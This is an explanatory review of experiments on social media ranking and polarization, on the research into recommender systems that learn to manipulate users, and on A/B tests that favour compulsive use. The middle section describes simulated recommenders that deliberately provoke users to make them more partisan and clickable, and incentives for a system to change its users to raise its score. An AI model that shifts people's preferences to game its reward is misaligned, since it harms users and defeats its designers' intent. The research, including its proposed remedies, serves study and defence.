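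The asymmetry might also come from the kind of person who avoids the default feed. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but a trait the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to the asymmetry.

### Engagement or the owner's politics

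Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and a year later he endorsed Trump. The feed may have favoured conservative posts because they drew engagement, or because Musk wanted it to.

Considerable evidence supports the engagement explanation. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm clearly favoured popular posts. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention, and that the same process could favour a different side in another country.

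The treatment of news outlets may explain part of the tilt. The ranked feed cut posts from liberal outlets and from conservative outlets by a little over half each. But the chronological feeds contained nearly three times as many posts from liberal outlets as from conservative ones, so liberal content lost more. A program that demoted news could produce this result without any rule about politics.

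Even so, the owner could have decided to demote news, and a preference for right-wing posts in 2016 doesn't rule out deliberate promotion of them in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the platform owner's preferences, but don't claim to know what those were. Comparing posts that the program predicted would get the same engagement would separate the explanations, but only X has those predictions. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than engagement must have lifted them. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that X's feed changed opinions, but much weaker evidence that engagement ranking itself pushes people to the right.

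### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives to the companies' rankings, three picked from a competition they held and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen users, while a control group kept the normal feeds. The final sample had 9,386 people.

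One ranking promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

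Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that included a feeling thermometer and a question about friendship with people from the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to two and a half years of the national trend. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Individually, only the ranking that demoted outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) had statistically significant effects.

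The result is fragile on its own. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold by luck. They found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy across party lines or support for political violence. Many participants also dropped out. The survey before the election received 5,700 responses and the last one received 3,739, although the people who left didn't differ detectably from those who stayed. In favour of the finding, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the change on the thermometer is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

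Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, as one would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds to keep people there. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X's engineers had evidently not found the ranking that kept these users there longest, so at least some of the hostility in its feed wasn't making them stay longer. Facebook had found something similar when it stopped counting angry reactions.

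An index of users' recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both could replace posts from accounts people followed with posts from accounts they didn't, and news is often unpleasant. The ranking that demoted outrage reduced polarization without making experiences detectably worse.

### YouTube's recommendations

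In a separate line of research, researchers have mostly examined whether YouTube's recommendations trap viewers in a "filter bubble" of one-sided material. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have found little evidence of this. In one of those studies, published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to estimate the recommender's effect on what a person watches, so they could not measure changes in attitudes. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested people and found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues group that work with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

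### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological instead of ranked | 3 months | No change larger than about 0.03 SD | Fell substantially |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | No detectable change |
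| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | Rose by 0.14 SD when on |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |

Users' feelings about the parties changed when researchers selected posts by tone or content, but not when they switched a whole ranking on or off. The reason may be that switching the ranking changes users' exposure to hostile posts much less. The 2023 Twitter audit's figures suggest that a chronological feed would remove only about a sixth of hostile political tweets, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths. If the effect shrinks in proportion, their 2.1-degree change would become 0.4 degrees, or less than 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for any of these experiments to have detected.

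The other half of Piccardi's experiment fits this less well, because a rise of only 23% in exposure to hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. In the Twitter audit, ranking increased hostility by about as much, so switching it on in Gauthier's experiment should have had a similar effect, but it didn't. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues inserted may have been unusually provocative, or an effect that appears within a week may fade over seven weeks. Their estimate is also imprecise enough that the true effect could be a small fraction of 2.5 degrees.

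Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. People seldom change how they feel about a party in a few weeks, but many have no firm opinion about a particular investigation or a foreign president. As one would expect, Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions shifted on current events. Their sample was too small to compare groups reliably, but the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. If that is right, Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on these issues without disliking each other more.

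Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. In 2020, political posts made up 14% of what Facebook users in the Meta project's control group saw, and 5% on Instagram. In Gauthier's sample of X users, the share was about half. Reordering a feed that contains little politics can't do much to change users' views of the opposing party.

Guess and colleagues may have found no effect because they switched ranking off rather than on. If people keep the accounts and opinions they acquired from a ranked feed, an experiment that only turns ranking off will find no effect, however large the original one was. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have found political effects because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they followed. Their main example, a study that paid people to quit Facebook for a month in 2018, is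 weaker than it looks. Cunningham shows that half of its effect on "polarization" came from a question about how often people had seen news that explained each party's point of view. The study's two measures of affective polarization didn't change significantly.

### What changing one user at a time misses

In every one of these experiments, the people around a participant carried on as before. Her friends saw their usual feeds and posted their usual posts, and politicians wrote for the same ranking as everyone else. Write $Y(a, b)$ for a user's attitude when her own feed is $a$ and everybody else's is $b$, with 0 for the old ranking and 1 for the new one. The experiments estimate

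$$Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

but a company that changes its ranking for everyone causes

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

The difference $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$ is the effect on one user of changing everyone else's feed, and no experiment that randomises individuals can measure it.

The 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts allows a rough estimate of part of what would happen if everyone had the new feed. Users' own posts became about 0.4% less toxic for each 1% cut in the toxicity they saw. If everyone had the new feed, other users would read these milder posts and write milder posts in turn. Adding up the rounds gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the first effect. This modest multiplier leaves out creators and politicians who change what they write because the ranking rewards something else. Stray and colleagues think this second effect could be larger.

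Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect on polarization is much higher, at 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments could measure, after allowing for years of exposure, other platforms and the influence of friends. He concludes that the experiments' results are consistent with social media having caused the entire rise in American polarization. That seems a little strong, since 20 times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, a bit over half of the rise. But he is right that a tiny effect on one person over six weeks doesn't imply a tiny effect on a country over ten years.

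Surveying individuals would not reveal how segregated audiences are, because segregation is a property of the whole network. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a model of Italian political Twitter from retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and another determines which of those the user retweets. They then replaced the model's ranked feed with a chronological one for everybody. In every month, simulated users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more.

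The model's estimates of segregation correlate only moderately with the real figures (0.61). The model also treats what politicians and outlets posted as fixed, so it omits the adaptation that the Polish and Spanish parties described to Facebook. Its result conflicts with Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, in which a chronological feed left partisan sorting as strong as before.

A real test would have to change the feed for whole communities at once and compare them with communities left alone. Only the company could do that on Facebook or X. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that researchers should use open networks such as Bluesky more, because outsiders can build and run their own ranking programs there without asking permission, although most people use other platforms.

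The best evidence on social media's total effect on polarization comes from population trends, and it counts against a dominant role. Affective polarization in the United States had been rising for some 20 years before social media existed, and cable television and talk radio still supply much of the partisan material that Americans hear. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization rose most among the groups least likely to be online. Those figures stop six years before Facebook adopted its 2018 formula, so they are weak evidence about the ranked feeds that critics have in mind. In the international comparison, which runs to 2020, polarization rose in some countries and fell in others, with no clear link to how many people were online.

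## How a recommender could learn to change its users

A feed may change what people like or believe by accident. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the more worrying possibility that a recommender learning by trial and error might come to change its users because this raises its score, although no engineer specified it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) summarise the argument in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A recommender's job is to predict what its users will do, and it can do this better if it makes them more predictable.

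Some people are also easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*).

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term in its title for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself caused. A recommender's inputs are its users, who may develop new interests or leave. Suppose a news site predicts the clicks of 60 sports fans with 90% accuracy and those of 40 other readers with 50% accuracy, or 74% overall. If the front page fills with sport and half of the other readers leave, overall accuracy rises to 80%, although the site predicts each reader's clicks no better than before.

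Such shifts can be harmless or even the purpose of a system. A collision warning, for example, changes crash data by preventing crashes. Krueger and colleagues object only when a program raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend.

### When an incentive affects behaviour

In this literature, a program has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the program's score, whether or not the program has motives. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, incentives that are revealed to the learner, and incentives that the learner pursues.

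On the invented news site, there is an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, because accuracy would rise if they left. Training reveals this incentive only if a capable enough program, given enough experience, would learn to drive them away more often than by chance. If the training score covers one click at a time and ignores who comes back, the program shouldn't learn to do this. Even when training reveals the incentive, a program may not pursue it, perhaps because it has too little data or because it learns an easier way to raise accuracy instead.

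Engineers often rely, knowingly or not, on short-sighted training to keep such incentives hidden. Hiding them doesn't guarantee that users stay the same, since a program can drive people away without any incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues wouldn't want a program with an incentive to keep people's tastes fixed either, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments.

### A game against one's own past

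To test whether short-sighted training really hides an incentive, Krueger and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round a learner cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating would be the better choice if training gave the next round more than half the weight of the current one. Krueger and colleagues gave it no weight, so a learner that behaves as they intended will defect.

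(The names are confusing, because here cooperation counts as failure. It stands for giving up some reward now to change the situation in a way that pays later, as a recommender might give up a click today for a more predictable user tomorrow.)

With ordinary training, learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that engineers use to tune learning algorithms. It trains several learners side by side and, at regular intervals, compares their latest rewards, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. When the population was large, the learners often cooperated.

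The reason is easiest to see for a learner that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$. It gains a point whenever it cooperated in the last round, loses half a point whenever it cooperates now, and loses another half point regardless. Its average reward is

$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

A learner that cooperates 80% of the time averages a reward of −0.1, and one that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4. The outer loop compares only rewards, so it tends to copy the first learner and discard the second, even though training pushes both towards defection.

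Selection between learners thus opposes the training within each one, as selection among mice opposed selection among sperm in Lewontin's example. In the Price equation, the covariance between cooperating and being copied is positive, but the transmission term is negative because learners drift towards defection between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues did not change the rewards or train the learners to look ahead, but they found more cooperation when the rounds were closer together, which left less time for this drift. They also found more cooperation in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner.

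The outer loop selected cooperators even when it compared learners after every round, so its longer time horizon can't fully explain this. Krueger and colleagues suspect another cause is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its current reward.

They found that short-sighted training can fail to hide an incentive even without an outer loop. Their example was a learner that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. It mostly defected after defecting and cooperated after cooperating, so it underestimated the value of defection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

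Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the game so that each one starts from the situation another has left. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to a rival. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. A companion test, in which a learner could make one number easier to predict by mispredicting another, gave similar results.

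### A toy news site

The researchers then simulated a simple news site. Users of several types arrive, a program chooses the topic of the top article for each user, and each user clicks on an article according to their interests. When the program shows a topic at the top to one type of user, users of that type become more interested in it. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The program is scored only on how accurately it predicts clicks.

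With population-based training, the programs became more accurate, and did so faster. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A more accurate program might change users more simply because it is better at choosing topics they already like, which reinforces their interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared programs at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less with population-based training than without it, and above 60% they changed more. Apparently only fairly accurate programs could exploit the incentive to change users.

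Context swapping didn't work on the news site, so a remedy that passes a simple test may still fail in a more complicated setting.

In the simulation, showing people a topic makes them more interested in it by assumption. The simulation therefore shows that an outer loop can enlarge a change that is already happening, but not whether real feeds change users. Krueger and colleagues report the same broad pattern under other settings, as long as the site starts with a fairly even mix of users and loyalty changes faster than interests.

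### Provoking users first and pleasing them later

Some recommenders have this incentive even without an outer loop. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, so later clicks count as well as the next one. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as such a program changing a user's opinions or interests as part of a strategy to increase engagement. By the paper's definition, a program exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' tastes.

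Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a program that shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. They assume that seeing posts from the other side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own. They base this on research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

The trained program mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for about the first quarter of the series, and their clicks indicated their politics. Next it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't raise the centrist user's clicks in this way, so it showed that user what they already preferred.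 It went through the same stages with partisan users who weren't in its training.

Provoking a user is more likely to increase total clicks when the series of posts is longer. One of the simulated users starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so opening with a right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 29 posts to go, the program still gains clicks overall if this raises the chance of a click on each left-wing post by more than 0.3/29, or about one percentage point. With nine posts to go, the chance would have to rise by more than 3.3 points. If the program counts only clicks on the current post, provoking the user never increases the count.

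Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which showed random posts for the first third of the series and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as well as the trained program. They consider this worrying, because training settled on tampering every time they repeated it, even though safer strategies did about as well. It might also be reassuring, since a company could then give up tampering without losing much. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarized users a little, and comparing it with the trained program doesn't cleanly measure how much tampering adds to the score.

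The simulated users also do nothing to protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting. It cites surveys in which users make such choices, and a theory that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. If people do return to their baseline, the benefit of changing them would fade.

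Simulations with language models give weak evidence for the opposite. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher as they browsed, particularly after 20 pages. The model may simply have been responding to a history full of horror films, and the paper calls for further validation.

### Estimating the changes before launch

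Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies estimate, before release, how a new recommender would change people. Engineers first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, then uses those preferences to predict their next choice. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what people actually chose.

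Engineers can then use the model to simulate what happens over time. At each step, the new recommender offers some items, the model simulates the user's choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next step. Repeating the simulation many times shows where people's preferences would probably end up.

Deciding whether a change is bad is harder, so Carroll and colleagues instead define a region of changes they trust. They use two reference points, the preferences people had at the start and the preferences they would develop if a recommender showed them random items. The distance from either one is

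$$D = \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \right)$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item a user chooses at step $t$, $u_t$ describes the user's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ describes the trusted preferences. Each product measures how well the item suits the corresponding preferences. A large distance means the items suit people mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences.

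The researchers tried this on simulated users. When these users' preferences moved towards certain values, they chose less randomly and so became easier to satisfy. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. In the last two rows of the table, training also rewarded items that suited the two sets of trusted preferences.

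| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised for shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-sighted, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would have found worthless, or worse, if their preferences hadn't changed. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced the long-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though few companies would consider it so. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-sighted one, but less strongly.

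These figures depend on users' true preferences, which are known for simulated users but not for real people. The researchers therefore repeated the training with their estimated model in place of the users. On the sum of the three measures, the model gave the worst recommender, the unpenalised long-sighted one, 7.17, more than double its true total of 3.36. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, whose true total was 15.52. The method could therefore be useful for comparing recommenders even when its absolute estimates are poor.

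Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change but reject random items as the standard for the right kind. Some changes are welcome. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, for fear of missing out. They argue that a recommender should ask people about such "meta-preferences", meaning what they want their own preferences to be. They concede that a program could then try to change the meta-preferences instead.

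Holding people to their old preferences also has a drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A recommender rewarded according to an outdated model of her preferences would keep showing her too little about politics.

### Which platforms rank for the long term

Platforms have begun to adopt the kind of training that makes these incentives a concern. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list YouTube and Meta among the companies that seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning for long-term metrics. One of the original motives was to reduce clickbait. (They raise a similar concern about chatbots that companies train on people's approval.)

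The Chinese company Kuaishou has tested reinforcement learning on a very large scale. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that estimates the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024 the company gave it to 20% of users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. (The paper equates a retention gain of this size with millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of even a billion users is 210,000.)

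"Long-term" can mean only until the end of the current session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test of a reinforcement learning system with this limit on 40 million users of a video platform. The system increased long watches, defined as those lasting at least ten seconds, by 15.81% compared with ranking that considered one step at a time.

Pinterest, where people save images to return to, has tested ranking that optimises for what users do later. In a two-month experiment in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, the company ranked related images partly by whether people would come back to the ones they saved. Clicks on these return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) described ranking that learns from what users do after a recommendation. Pinterest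 tested it on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks and judged it partly by the number of daily, weekly and monthly users.

Real platforms use ranking that looks ahead, and it raises their metrics. But watch time and retention would rise whether a recommender had found people better videos or made them easier to please, so these metrics can't measure how much it manipulates people's preferences. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation occurs in practice.

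### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a more informative test on real users, a campaign to get them to sleep that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Other users kept the normal ranking.

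The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group. About 18% of those with the altered ranking received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, people with the altered ranking used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, games' share of their recommendations was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, and books' share was 2.4% smaller.

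Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking program detected tastes it had missed. It had seldom shown celebrity videos to some people who liked them, so it had little data on that preference. The reminder supplied the missing data, and the program adjusted its later recommendations. On this reading, the reminder changed the program's estimate of the users without changing the users themselves.

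The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content, an alternative that Luo and colleagues examine. People who stayed up late for a week might also have formed a habit, and late-night viewers might watch more games, which would change the mix of videos watched without revealing hidden tastes. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in the eight weeks afterwards, much less than games. Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained most had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

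The effect is also surprisingly large. Assuming the campaign affected only people who saw a reminder because of it, one video of less than 30 seconds raised their late-night use by 93%.

Staff chose to promote the reminders, so the experiment doesn't show a program learning to change people to raise its score. But changing one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user gets in a day affected people's behaviour for weeks. Russell's hypothesis depends on recommendations having lasting effects like this, and small simulations can't establish that they do.

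### Why proof is hard

A deployed recommender could tamper with its users for a long time before an outsider could prove it. Platforms keep most of their systems secret. When Twitter published code in 2023, it withheld the learned parameters of its prediction models, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider the most important part for auditing manipulation. A company could run its own audit, but publishing proof of manipulation would damage its reputation.

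A feed's contents are also ambiguous evidence of whether a recommender has learned to change its users. In 2023, Twitter's ranked feed contained more posts from users' political opponents than the chronological feed did, which resembles the provocation stage in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But the ranking's high weight on replies could produce the same pattern even if these posts made no one more partisan later.

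Researchers would also have to agree on what users would have been like without the recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Each comparison would give a different answer, and choosing between them is partly a moral decision. If people became more partisan with a random feed, for example, few would call that change safe just because it happened without the recommender.

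Even the popularity of films on Netflix has no stable baseline, because titles constantly arrive and leave. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which analyses an experiment there, therefore sorts titles by how much both groups together watched them during the experiment, rather than by their share of viewing beforehand.

Asking people avoids some of these problems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask Facebook users how much time they want to spend there next month, and that platforms could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Meta would have an obvious conflict of interest if users said they wanted to spend less time on Facebook.

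A company could test this much better than any outsider. For several months, it could randomly assign people to feeds ranked for either immediate or long-term engagement, then give everyone the same feed and compare what they choose and what they say they like. A lasting difference would show that ranking for long-term engagement had changed people, though not whether the change was for the worse.

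### Short-sighted ranking and its outer loops

Many feeds may have no incentive to change their users. A model that predicts clicks learns to match clicks already on record, so training doesn't reward it for making someone easier to predict next month. On a platform that simply sorts posts by these predictions, changing users might raise total engagement, but the model's training doesn't reward that either.

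This is a good reason to doubt that every engagement-based feed manipulates its users in Russell's sense. Such feeds can still change people. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, short-sighted ranking also shifted preferences, and people on X who switched to the ranked feed began to follow new accounts. A side effect like this may stop at any point, but a program rewarded for changing people has an incentive to continue until further change no longer raises its reward.

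Companies also repeatedly retrain and tune short-sighted models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that this process might favour long-term manipulation if that raises profits, even when each model predicts only the next click. An A/B test could have this effect. Users normally stay with one version of a product throughout a test, so if that version makes them easier to please, the resulting gains count in its favour.

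Context swapping here would mean moving users between versions every day. No version would then benefit much from the changes it caused, but the company also couldn't tell which version made people stay, which it often wants to know.

Selection of this kind is probably weaker at a company than in the prisoner's dilemma. Krueger and colleagues found that it grew with the number of learners and the frequency of copying, and a company that compares a few versions over several weeks has few learners and copies them rarely. But the company may run such tests for years, and each new version builds on the last winner.

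## How product experiments select for compulsive use

Many A/B tests compare two versions of a product that differ by a single feature. For example, autoplay starts the next video without a tap, endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, and notifications prompt people to reopen an app. If the feature increases time on the app or the number of people who open it each day, it usually stays, and the next test starts from a product that includes it.

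Outsiders rarely see companies' product experiments, but they can sometimes test what happens when a feature is removed. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) found that turning autoplay off reduced both daily viewing and session length among 76 American Netflix users. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience.

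A feature can lead to compulsive use without anyone intending it. Aza Raskin, who devised endless scrolling in 2006, told the BBC in 2018 that he hadn't set out to addict people and felt guilty about the result.

### Forty successful tests

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self shows what can happen when many such features accumulate. Its invented user wanted ten items per session and gained a benefit of 5. Each item beyond ten reduces her benefit by 1, so her benefit from a longer session is 15 minus the number of items. Suppose a company adds features one at a time, and each lengthens her session by 1% purely by making the feed harder to put down.

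| Features added | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 41 | 0 | 0 |

With the forty-first feature, the session would do the user more harm than good, so she would stop opening the app. An A/B test would detect this, and the company would drop that feature. But it would keep the other forty, which together would have lengthened her session by 49% and removed nearly all of its benefit to her.

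Real users differ, so some would leave much earlier, and real features are also convenient. But the example shows that testing each feature against the previous version, rather than the original product, can hide a large change.

### A harm that takes longer than two weeks

Suppose more frequent notifications raise each remaining user's time on an app by 3%, but also drive away an extra 0.25% of users every week. After two weeks, total time is 2.5% higher than it would have been without the change, so a team that decides then will keep it. The gain disappears by about the twelfth week, and after a year total time is 9.6% lower.

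These numbers are invented, but Facebook saw the same pattern when it sent more notifications.

Facebook had a financial reason to look for that harm, because it was losing engagement. If a feature makes people lose sleep but doesn't make them use the app less, even a year-long test of engagement will miss the harm, and someone has to ask users how they are to find it.

### How much use people would rather avoid

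In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use people would avoid if they could. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their screen time. They paid some participants to cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for about three weeks. They gave others a tool for setting daily limits on their own use.

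The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the people who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. About a third of the effect remained at first, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. A feature that increases use could likewise have a delayed effect, as the habit builds up after the test ends.

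Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own app use. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody was paid to set them. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to restrict her own future use. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The 31% figure depends on the model more than the estimates in minutes do, and it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicts. Participants were adults who agreed to let researchers track their phones during the first months of the pandemic. A company that judges features by time spent still counts that 31% of use as success, along with the rest.

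### What happens to people who quit

Using an app more than intended may be a nuisance without harming people's mental health. Researchers measure the effect on mental health by paying people to stop using an app. The 2018 experiment that paid people to quit Facebook for a month found that their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, as part of the Meta election project. Some participants deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while the comparison group did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations more in the six-week Facebook group than in the comparison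 group, and by 0.041 more in the six-week Instagram group. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

An effect of 0.06 standard deviations would move the median person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, but it matters more across a whole country. If emotional states follow a bell curve and everyone's gets worse by 0.06 standard deviations, the share of people below the level that used to mark the bottom 10% rises to 11.1%, or 11,000 more people per million.

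Participants also knew they had quit. Those who expected to feel better may have reported feeling better, and no experiment of this kind has a convincing placebo. As in the feed experiments, their friends carried on as before, so quitting may have left participants out of things.

A company would struggle to trace an effect this small (0.06 standard deviations) to any one feature. To have an 80% chance of detecting the whole effect, it would need about 4,400 survey responses from each of two groups, which a large platform could easily collect. But if twenty features each caused a twentieth of the effect, detecting one feature's share would take about 1.7 million responses from each group. Measuring time spent doesn't require a survey, because the app records it automatically for every user.

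### The dispute over adolescents

The participants in both deactivation experiments were adults, but the public argument is mostly about children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Many researchers who study the question think the data don't support this.

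Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible analyses to avoid picking a convenient one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this average mixes social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media, they put the correlation with poor mental health at around 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation, ten times as much. Both figures can be right, since they measure different things. Neither shows what causes what, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more.

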